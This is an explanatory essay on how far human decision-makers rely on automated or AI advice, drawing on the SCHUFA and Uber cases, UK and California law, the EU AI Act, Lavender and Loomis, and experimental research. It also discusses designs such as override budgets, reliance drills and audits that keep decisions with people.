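This shows outsiders that a "Critical" finding does not by itself prevent a release, but that poor test results can. They cannot tell how OpenAI weighed its experts' advice. The public record would be the same whether the advisory group recommended releasing Astra with exactly these limits, opposed the release and was overruled, or wanted fewer limits than the leadership imposed.

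The company appears to have put caution ahead of commercial interest when it stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, which is some evidence that its checks can have an effect. The decision isn't evidence that the advisers made the final decision, since leaders might have reached the same view from the test results alone, or from fear of the reaction if something went wrong.

Anyone can look up how an FDA committee voted on a new drug and what the agency then did, so Daval and colleagues could compare the two. An AI developer has a good reason to keep some details secret, because a full account of a model's skill at cyberattacks could help attackers. That reason does not apply to whether its leaders accepted or rejected a recommendation.

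### External auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord in which the companies promised to allow closer outside scrutiny. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

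An external auditor might tell the board something that the company's own staff have missed or prefer not to say. Its influence will depend on what it can inspect, who chooses and pays it, and whether it sees a model before release or only checks the paperwork afterwards. An auditor that starts work after the company has set a launch date would be in much the same position as Aghion and Tirole's thesis jury.

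An auditor also answers a narrower question than a release committee. It can find that a company followed its own procedures and that the test results are genuine. Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable requires judgment and depends on values, and the people exposed to the risk have as much claim to be heard on it as the auditor. The accord has no legal force, so a company could reject its auditor's findings without breaking the law. The European Union's scientific panel on AI, by contrast, gets its advisory role from legislation.

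### A proposal for collective control

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that, at many stages, developers make choices that the people affected by an AI system should make together. They list eight such stages, from deciding whether to build a system for a given purpose to deciding how it should behave in use, and connect most of them to known problems in voting theory.

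The stage most closely related to a release decision comes before development starts, when stakeholders would agree on the tests a finished system must pass. Choosing a few tests from a long list is like electing a committee, and voting theory has rules for electing committees that represent different groups fairly. To set the pass mark for each test, Bachmann and colleagues suggest procedures based on the median, the middle answer when all answers are put in order.

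Suppose five groups propose limits on how often a system may give harmful answers: 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 10%. The median is 1% and the average is 2.7%. If the last group exaggerates and says 100%, the average rises to nearly 21% but the median stays at 1%, so the group gains nothing by exaggerating. Setting several pass marks at once is harder, because groups may accept a looser limit on one test in return for a stricter one on another. Bachmann and colleagues say they know of no method with fairness guarantees for choosing the tests and the pass marks together.

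They also propose a way to check whether a finished system responds to the people it affects. They treat the system as a voting rule, a function *f* that takes a user's request *X* and the stated preferences of *n* stakeholders and gives an answer:

*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*.

One can then test *f* against the standards theorists apply to elections. For example, no one should get a worse answer because they stated their preferences, and the system should not give an answer if everyone prefers another possible one. A simple check is to run the system with and without the stakeholders' preferences. The procedure has failed if they prefer the answer the system gives without that information.

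Equal treatment is a basic demand on elections, but it doesn't carry over well to AI systems, because a developer who ignores all stakeholders also treats them equally, and some people may deserve more influence because the system affects them more. Bachmann and colleagues leave open who the stakeholders are and how to weigh them. They think these questions need a democratic answer too, for instance from a council of citizens with expert advisers, though somebody would have to decide who appoints the council.

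Their formal model also excludes the company that controls the system from the stakeholders, because the company ultimately decides what *f* is. They describe the agreed pass marks for the early stage as binding, but they do not design an institution that could enforce them. They also warn that developers can easily cite technical needs to set public opinion aside. One remedy they consider is to let people vote only among designs that are powerful enough for the task. Whoever draws up that list would have the same hidden influence as anyone else who draws up a shortlist.

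Close results would be the most difficult. Suppose the groups have agreed on a limit of 1%, and the finished system gives harmful answers in 1.1% of tests, with a margin of error of 0.3 points. The company says it has met the standard within the margin, but two of the five groups disagree. Bachmann and colleagues foresee such disputes and say that another collective decision may be needed on whether the system has passed. If the company refuses to hold that vote, or loses it and releases the system anyway, their model provides no way to stop it.

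## When the law treats advice as the decision

A company that ignores its auditor under the White House accord breaks no law. Courts more often hear the opposite complaint, that someone with the power to decide followed advice so closely that the adviser, or a computer, in effect made the decision. If a court agrees, the affected person may be entitled to an explanation, and the court sometimes overturns the decision. Most of these cases arise under data protection law, so they concern data-based scores. An older rule of public law also covers advice from people.

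### A refused loan

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted this article in the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that predicts how likely consumers are to repay a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96%, according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to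 Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It described its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions about contracts, so on its account the score was only advice.

The CJEU rejected this defence. It read the word "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse consumers whose scores are too low. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

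The judges also feared a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about its logic. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, OQ could not demand this information from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She could ask the bank, but banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The judgment thus attaches legal duties to something close to real authority, although its evidence for that authority is thin. "Almost all cases" describes how often a bank's decision agrees with the score, and a bank might refuse most people with low scores because their income and debts also look bad. A better test would compare applicants just above and just below a bank's cutoff. Their finances should be nearly identical, so a sharp drop in approvals below the cutoff would show that the score made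 the difference. The CJEU did not need such a test, because it took the facts from the German court.

### Who has to prove reliance

Genicot welcomes the judgment but points out an awkward consequence. The same score can be a decision at one bank and not at another, depending on whether the bank treats it as conclusive or as one factor among several. SCHUFA must give people certain information before it processes their data, when it may not know how its customers will use the score. Employers and insurers use credit scores too. Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision, and notes that American law already requires credit agencies to disclose scores regardless of how they are later used.

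German courts have since disagreed about what a claimant must prove. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reviews the cases two years after the judgment. The regional court in Leipzig required only an abstract risk that the score would determine a decision. The court in Bayreuth presumed that the score had this influence, given SCHUFA's central place in the credit market. It awarded €3,000 in damages when SCHUFA failed to prove otherwise. SCHUFA said it would appeal both judgments. But higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg have required specific proof that the score determined the claimant's own case, noting that the law also requires lenders to consider income and assets.

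The higher courts are right that the CJEU laid down no general presumption. But their approach partly reopens the gap in legal protection that worried the CJEU, because the claimant would have to obtain evidence of how the bank used the score, and the bank holds that evidence. The Bayreuth court's presumption is more practical. SCHUFA can still rebut it by showing that the bank gave the score little weight, and it can ask the bank, its customer, more easily than a rejected borrower can.

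Regulators have also applied the judgment. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that in September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited a credit agency, KSV1870, from scoring a complainant for use in automated decisions without consent. OQ's case returned to Wiesbaden, where the court ruled that companies must explain the procedures and principles behind automated decisions in a precise and accessible form, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

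The SCHUFA reasoning would probably not apply to a grant ranking that averages reviewers' marks, because people have judged each application even though a computer calculates the average. The reasoning could well apply if AI judges ranked homeless families and a shelter filled its places from the top of the list. Article 22 doesn't cover rankings of AI systems, because it protects a person only from decisions about that person.

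### Uber's reviewers in Krakow

An organisation can also avoid Article 22 by showing that a person took a real part in the decision. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that this part must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to distinguish advice from a decision in April 2023, after Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber's internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's output.

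Uber said that its staff in Krakow had investigated every case by hand. A lower court had accepted that these reviews were real, but the appeal court found that they were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation that Fountain Court Chambers quotes. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the appeal court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a suspended driver and then used that conversation to decide whether to close the account.

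The court held that three of the four decisions were solely automated. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, which made human involvement plausible enough. All four drivers got the same result, so the court must have based the distinction on what happened beforehand. An interview can bring out facts that the software lacks, such as an innocent reason for an odd route. But an interview can also be a formality, and the court did not require proof that the driver's answers could have changed the outcome.

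Uber also had to explain the automated decisions to the drivers. In October 2023, another Amsterdam court found that it had not done so properly for two drivers. ADCU, the drivers' union that brought the case, put the penalties at €584,000 in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

### Every candidate on the list

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone.

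The change also made such decisions easier to justify. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes how the law moved from a general prohibition to permission with safeguards on 5 February 2026. A British organisation can usually automate a decision completely unless the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have someone review it if they ask. A British employer whose human review is a sham therefore has to add these safeguards, while a German employer would also need one of the three exceptions in Article 22.

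In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, expects the reviewer to have authority to alter the decision, enough training to understand the system's limits, and the relevant facts. She must act before the decision takes effect, and for every person. Occasional spot checks don't count, and neither does designing the system beforehand.

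The rule about every person matters most for rankings. When the ICO looked at recruitment tools, most employers told it that the tools only supported decisions by their hiring managers, but ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reaches a different conclusion. In one case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager can see everyone's answers but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. In another example, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score and answers, and also has their CVs. The ICO regards this as meaningful involvement, although a tool ranked the candidates in both cases.

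Suppose 400 people apply, and a manager spends five minutes on each of the top 40 and five seconds on each of the others. She finishes in about four hours, but only 40 of the 400 decisions are really hers. Five minutes for everyone would take 33 hours and use up much of the time the employer bought the tool to save. The ICO sets no minimum time, and a manager can reject an applicant without an essential licence in seconds. For less obvious cases, the employer has to give the manager time to read the applications or admit that the tool rejects people and provide the safeguards.

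The ICO's guidance was still a draft in August 2026, but it will inform a statutory code of practice. According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), courts will probably have to take the finished code into account.

### Firing by software in California

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which applies from 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee must receive a notice that the employer relied primarily on the system, and can ask for a description of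 the data it used about them.

The requirement is weaker than it looks, because the reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same data that went into the system. If a faulty clock wrongly recorded an employee as late on ten mornings, the attendance log will match the software's warning. The law lists personnel files and witness interviews as possible sources, and these could expose the error, but it does not require either. Sele and Chugunova's participants, who had only the same facts as the model, could not pick out its large errors.

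National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law also does not define "primarily relies", so litigation over the phrase is as likely as it was over "draws strongly". But once an employee shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Employees therefore avoid the problem that defeated borrowers in Munich and Nuremberg.

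The governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. That bill would have covered hiring and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The new law covers neither, so it would not help the ICO's red candidates or a driver who works as a contractor.

### Discretion that an official may not give away

Public law restricted deference long before computers gave advice. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), an English company appealed to the housing minister for permission to extract gravel from good farmland. He refused, explaining that his policy was to keep such land closed to gravel working whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister's objection had in effect decided the appeal, over which he had no legal power.

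The housing minister was free to consult his colleague, give the colleague's view great weight and agree with it. His mistake was leaving himself nothing to decide once his colleague objected. An official who automatically adopts a panel's first choice makes the same mistake.

A fixed rule can bind an official in the same way, but courts allow rules that leave room for exceptions. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, also decided in 1970, a company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The government refused the company an investment grant because government policy excluded items costing less than £25. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the refusal. Lord Reid said that an authority handling many applications may have a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as the authority is willing to listen to anyone with something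 new to say.

By this standard, an English funder could lawfully use a payline if its officials really considered arguments for exceptions. American agencies work under their own statutes, and Executive Order 14332 is stricter because it bars even routine deference.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered how far a judge may rely on a risk score. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to driving a car without its owner's consent and trying to flee the police. A commercial tool called COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sending him to prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the tool's maker kept its formula secret.

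The court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider COMPAS but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and any report containing the score must carry warnings about its limits, including the secrecy of the formula and doubts about how it treats minorities.

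Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. He may have believed this, but nobody can check whether it was true, and he may not have known himself. In Green and Chen's experiment, a risk score led people to give more weight to risk, apparently without their noticing. A judge affected in this way could still list independent reasons for a long sentence. The Wisconsin rule is therefore more useful against judges who have no reasons besides the score than against judges whom the score has subtly influenced.

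Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, was less tolerant of secrecy. After a school reform in 2015, a computer program assigned teachers to posts across the country, and some were sent far from home and could not find out why. In April 2019, the court ruled that being unable to understand how the program had assigned the posts was in itself a legal defect. The court thought automation was suitable for large numbers of standard decisions. But officials exercise their discretion when they write the program's rules, so a court must be able to examine those rules.

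In a judgment that December, the court added that a person must be able to check, confirm or contradict the automated decision. It also held that a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency this requires, so it cannot rely on business secrecy. The Italian approach makes decisions easier to challenge, because a teacher who can see the rule can show that the program misapplied it. In Wisconsin, the defendant can check the facts that went into the score, but not how the tool weighed them.

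### Duties that start before the decision

Courts usually examine human involvement after someone has suffered harm, but Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, stop the system, and disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

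These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Meanwhile, the GDPR still applies to automated decisions about people.

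Article 14 gives the overseer tools and authority, but it cannot ensure that she uses them well. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database, the Act also requires two people to verify the match separately. This helps if they make different mistakes, which is less likely when both are looking at the same blurred picture.

For the most powerful general-purpose AI models, the Act's adviser is a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel may send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is powerful enough to fall under the stricter rules on systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model and ultimately restrict it or order its withdrawal, but it does not have to, and it can also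 act without an alert.

The panel therefore has no veto, and the Commission is responsible for the result. This fits the rule in *Lavender*, provided the Commission examines the panel's reasons instead of treating every alert as conclusive. The written reasons give it something to examine, which a bare vote or a leaderboard rank would not. If an alert later became public, they would also make it harder for the Commission to explain why it had ignored a serious warning.

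### What a court can check afterwards

Nobody can observe whether a person thought about a case, so courts and regulators rely on indirect evidence. The power to depart from the advice is the easiest thing to prove but, on its own, the least informative. Under the UK's rules for its intelligence services, a decision is not entirely automated if the process includes an opportunity for someone to accept, reject or influence it. The dispatcher who clicks on the first name a hundred times a day would pass that test. Past use of the power is better evidence. Uber's claim about the reviews would have been much more believable if it had shown that its team cleared 150 of the last 1,000 drivers the software flagged.

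The time a reviewer spends on a case is mainly useful as evidence that she did not review it properly. A manager who rejects 600 candidates in an eight-hour day has at most 48 seconds for each, and computer logs can show this even if her training manual requires her to read every answer. A long review time is weaker evidence that she considered the case, since she may have left the file open while she was at lunch.

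A court can also ask what information the reviewer saw, and when. The interview was decisive for the fourth Uber driver, and the ICO's recruiter had CVs as well as the ranking. Evidence from outside the system gives a reviewer a chance to catch errors that the system's own data would hide, but only if she sees it while she can still change the result. Under the ICO's guidance, a review after an automated decision has taken effect is a safeguard and does not make the decision a human one.

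Written reasons can be the most revealing evidence of how a decision was made, but they are also the easiest to fabricate. The housing minister lost in *Lavender* because his letter honestly explained how he had decided. If he had added a paragraph about the landscape, he might have won without giving the case any more thought. PayTechLaw advises banks to document how much weight they gave the score and the other criteria. Such a record is stronger evidence if an employee writes it for each applicant before the bank decides, and a court can compare it with others. The same two sentences repeated in 400 files are poor evidence that anyone considered each applicant individually.

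## Institutional designs that keep the decision with a person

Many governments assume that an official who may overrule a computed recommendation will catch its mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) tested that assumption against research on how people use advice. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven say that human involvement must be "meaningful". He found two flaws common to all three approaches.

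People mostly can't do the checking that oversight policies require. Their overrides tend to make decisions worse, and automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check the machine. Explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. Green thinks the problem lies partly in the task itself. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks them to check it, which is harder than making their own prediction.

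The policies also make faulty tools look acceptable and shift the blame for their errors to the people who use them. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the investigators had not chosen it.

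### Evidence first, then public approval

Green wants institutions to do most of the overseeing before anyone uses an algorithm. In the first of two stages, the agency must justify the algorithm in writing. Green considers some uses unacceptable however accurate the tool is, including facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the algorithm's permitted role depends on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved. A well-tested algorithm may largely settle decisions that follow fixed rules. If the decision needs judgment and the algorithm is unproven, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency would run these experiments first with members of the public and then with its own staff.

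In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's case and can reject it. Green's model is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. It requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's approval before using it.

Green may be too pessimistic about what people can do. He mentions as an exception that child-welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode wrong scores more often than correct ones. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checking court papers caught most of an AI's wrong recommendations and gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes. Such results weaken his claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. They also support his demand for trials, since only a trial could have shown that these reviewers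 did well with this tool.

Green's remedy also needs evidence. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) criticises people who call for human oversight because AI is unreliable, without asking whether humans would do better. The same criticism applies to replacing weak human oversight with a council vote. The councillors would read a report by the agency that wants the tool, and they might approve the tool as carelessly as an official approves a score. Green explains how the Cambridge ordinance works but doesn't say whether it has kept out bad tools.

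Leaving mixed cases to people alone during a long wait for proof could also lead to worse decisions. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people with an AI did considerably better than people without one. A short trial on past cases would reduce this risk, but it would work less well for a ranking such as the food charity's, where nobody can say which recipient was the right one. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests checks that don't depend on right answers, such as whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from their own organisation that independent judgment requires.

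Even a well-chosen ranking will sometimes be wrong, and a council cannot look at every case. The person who decides therefore needs working arrangements that help her notice errors and act on them.

### A judgment before the ranking

An official can record her own choice before she sees the ranking. She then has to consider the case without an answer in front of her, and there is a record of what the ranking changed. Green considers this a promising measure because experiments have found that it can improve how people use algorithms.

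In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the AI's top two answers made people much more accurate on the questions the AI got right, but did not meaningfully help on those it got wrong. This pattern did not appear when people answered parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. This supports hiding the AI's answer at first, although those participants never saw it.

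A recorded first answer can also affect whether people switch to an AI's answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from an AI's. Participants least confident in their answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those most confident. This pattern is sensible if confident people are usually right, but harmful if their confidence is unfounded. The analysis covers only 27 people and was not planned in advance.

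The official must reach a full decision before she sees the ranking, so the design suits a few important cases better than a hundred deliveries a day. A busy official may just type a guess. She may also stick too closely to her first answer, as people tend to do in the standard experiments on advice. Recording her view first may therefore lower accuracy if the ranking is much better than her own judgement.

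### Bands, margins and dissent

A ranking can present options to an official in groups, with margins of error and the assessors' disagreements, instead of giving each option an exact place. McLaughlin and Spiess's proof gives some theoretical support for leaving close options tied, and Kadekodi and colleagues' tiers are stable, but neither result shows what an official does with a tie.

The experimental evidence on showing an AI's uncertainty is mixed. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), seeing the AI's confidence helped people follow the AI when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. Asking people to reflect on their own confidence had little effect. But across many experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from displaying the AI's confidence.

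A clearer display can even give people false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new screen for checking AI agents' work that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Bands also leave the official with more to decide. If nine of ten options share a band and she has no time to compare them, she may pick the first one on the screen, so the software should at least shuffle the options within each band.

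### Who has to give reasons

Requiring officials to give reasons for every override makes agreement the easier choice. If agreeing takes one click and overriding takes half an hour of writing, an official with 20 doubtful cases would need ten extra hours to override the ranking in all of them. Kentucky's bail law had a mild version of this rule, but Albright's data cannot separate its effect from that of the recommendation itself. NIH also had such a rule, but some of its files contained no reason, so someone also has to read what officials write.

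Requiring reasons only for agreement would push officials towards disagreeing with the ranking, much as a ban on routine deference does. Asking an official to explain any change from her first judgment creates a less obvious bias, because it discourages her from learning from the ranking and so adds to people's existing tendency to stick with their own estimates.

On a neutral form, officials answer the same questions in every case: what they decided, which fact mattered most, and what evidence would have changed their minds. Filling it in takes time even in easy cases, and officials may paste in old answers. An organisation could keep the form to three sentences and have somebody read a random sample of the answers.

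### A budget of overrides

An organisation can also limit how often an official may depart from the ranking. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how she should use such a budget. (Pokharel also led the study of AI judges that ranked homeless households.) In their model, a caseworker has *K* overrides to use over *T* periods. In each period she sees how much good an override would do, an amount they call Δ. Let *V*(*τ*, *k*) be the total benefit she can expect with *τ* periods and *k* overrides left. She should override if

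Δ ≥ *V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1).

The right-hand side is what the override would be worth if she saved it.

Suppose she has two weeks and one override. In half the weeks, the default is already the best choice. In the rest, an override is equally likely to gain 2 or 10. An override saved for the second week is worth 3 on average, so in the first week she should pass up a gain of 2 but take a gain of 10. In the second week she should take either gain, because an unused override is worth nothing.

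Multiplying all the gains by a thousand would not change her choices. Pokharel and colleagues prove more generally that, for a broad class of distributions, how often she overrides depends on the shape of the distribution and not on the size of the gains. If the gains are 4 or 5, a saved override is worth only 2.25, and she should use it at the first opportunity. If nine in ten gains are worth 1 and the rest are worth 100, she should wait for a gain of 100.

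The model's caseworker always recognises a real gain, so a limit on overrides can only do harm. In the two-week example, it lowers the expected benefit from 6 to 4.75. A limit can therefore help only if some overrides are mistakes. The official who made about 15 overrides per hundred cases got only 3 of them right, which raised errors from 5 to about 14. If a limit of five overrides led her to keep the 3 good ones and 2 bad ones, there would be only 4 errors. If she couldn't tell which of her overrides were best, there would be about 8, still more than the 5 she would have made by always accepting the ranking.

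Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with homelessness records from St Louis for 2008 to 2014. The caseworkers had no formal limit, and the researchers inferred a default rule from their placements. When more people had recently left transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to override the inferred rule by sending a household to a basic shelter instead of transitional housing. The odds of this override were 19% lower for a typical increase in departures. Overrides were more frequent on Mondays and in October, when the fiscal year begins, though staffing and intake schedules could explain that. Caseworkers seem to respond to scarcity, but the records are not evidence that an imposed limit would improve decisions.

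A strict limit also treats people unequally. In the example, a household that would gain 2 gets the override in the second week but not in the first. English courts require officials who apply a policy to listen to anyone with something new to say, and an official who has used up her budget could not do that. It would be safer to let her exceed the budget and have a colleague look at the extra cases.

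### A supervisor's approval

Allegheny County requires written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and Green lists both among the practices that researchers should evaluate. The hotline workers' record does not show whether they would have done better or worse without the approval rule.

The effect depends on whether the supervisor can tell good overrides from bad. With the ranking that was right 80% of the time, the official's overrides left 18 errors per hundred cases. A supervisor who approved 90% of the official's good overrides and half of the bad ones would reduce that to about 14. One who approved 70% of each would raise it to nearly 19. A supervisor who reads only the same file and score as the official may well approve good and bad overrides at similar rates.

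Approval also takes up a senior person's time, and it misses the errors the official makes by following a wrong recommendation. Eight of those 18 errors were of this kind, so they would never reach the supervisor. If she must also write reasons for overrides and stay within a budget, she faces three burdens when she overrides a recommendation that she can avoid by agreeing.

### Planted errors

An organisation can test whether people are paying attention to the advice they receive by deliberately putting a mistake in it. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, compare these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send their staff. The investigator chooses a mistake that matters but isn't obvious, assesses the danger, runs the drill and checks that no harm followed. Anyone who misses the mistake gets a warning the first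 time and training if it happens again.

*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the output of a panel of three AI judges that rated teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. If an official choosing between two options rejected wrong and correct recommendations at those rates, her overrides would reduce errors only if the ranking was right less than about 81% of the time. Although the experts caught many of the errors, they revised their own ratings about as often after wrong outputs (21%) as after correct ones (17%). A drill that uses planted errors should therefore record both whether people notice the errors and what they decide.

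Hunter and colleagues warn that drills can damage morale, drive people to unmonitored AI tools or make them distrust good advice. If drills raised the experts' catch rate to 60% but their false objections to 20%, overriding the ranking would help only if it was right less than 75% of the time. The more watchful experts would then be worse at using a good ranking. In dangerous settings such as nuclear command, the researchers would run drills only in a separate training environment.

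Drills reveal more about an organisation than about one person, because someone who catches four of ten planted errors may have a true detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The planted errors must also be ones that the person being tested could discover, unlike the model's large errors in Sele and Chugunova's experiment.

### Audits of followed and overridden cases

An audit of overrides alone would miss the eight errors the official accepted. A better audit takes random samples of the cases where she overrode the advice and the cases where she followed it, and weights each sample by how common that kind of case is. The auditor also needs a record of what the official thought before she saw the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if a person's first judgment agrees with the advice, nobody can tell whether she relied on the advice. If nobody recorded the official's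 first judgments, the auditor has the same problem with every case where she followed the advice.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of an American food benefit programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by adding ordinary reviews of other cases. When the AI flagged all detectable errors, the figures were 21 and 27. The AI can't detect some errors, and checking its flags more carefully won't find them. The simulation concerned payment errors, but the same reasoning applies to a ranking that omits a fact.

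Outcome audits are slow and sometimes impossible, as the bail studies showed, but a committee that makes only four release decisions a year can still review the reasoning behind them.

### Fewer cases for each person

Every design described so far takes time, so an organisation that adopts them may have to limit caseloads. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) illustrates how much time can matter for AI reviewers. In its experiment, an AI model checked drafts that each had nine financial figures, and some drafts contained one planted error. The model caught a third of the errors when it could look up one figure and all of them when it could look up nine. People may behave differently. Dell'Acqua's recruiters became less careful because their AI was good, not because they were short of time.

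An organisation that limits reviewers' caseloads must also decide what happens to the remaining cases. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week, and that people review about 50 of them. Reading all the flagged records at 20 minutes each would occupy more than 800 people full-time. If the company gave its reviewers a comfortable caseload without hiring more, software would still choose the few records they saw. People at frontier AI companies still make the main release decisions, but the paper notes that AI agents summarise and filter the test results.

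### Appeals and suspension

A reviewer who has not seen the ranking can hear an appeal without being influenced by it, but also lacks its help. In the study of default judgments, unassisted people did worse than the AI on every requirement they checked. The reviewer could therefore decide first, then look at the ranking and the original decision. Even then, knowing that somebody appealed reveals part of the original result.

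Twelve of the laws in Green's survey give people a right to human intervention after an automated decision. He objects that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use the right. Appeals also correct errors in only one direction, since a company may appeal against an inspection of its AI system, but people endangered by an uninspected system have no decision to appeal against.

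When the same fault keeps returning, correcting it case by case wastes effort and leaves some people unprotected, so somebody needs the power to suspend the ranking. Green argues that an agency expecting many overrides should improve its algorithm or stop using it. Suppose a supplier claims that its ranking is right 95% of the time, and an audit of 100 random cases finds ten errors. If the claim were true, such an audit would find ten or more errors about 3% of the time, so the result is a reasonable ground for suspension.

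Staff who rely on the ranking for years may lose the skill to work without it, so the agency should have them keep deciding some cases unaided. The power to suspend the ranking should belong to someone other than the supplier or the manager whose targets depend on its speed.

### A count that anyone can repeat

In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) study online votes in which software chooses the arguments each voter sees. They argue that a ranking system whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct is unfit for a binding process however well it performs, just as an accurate vote count would be unacceptable if nobody could audit it.

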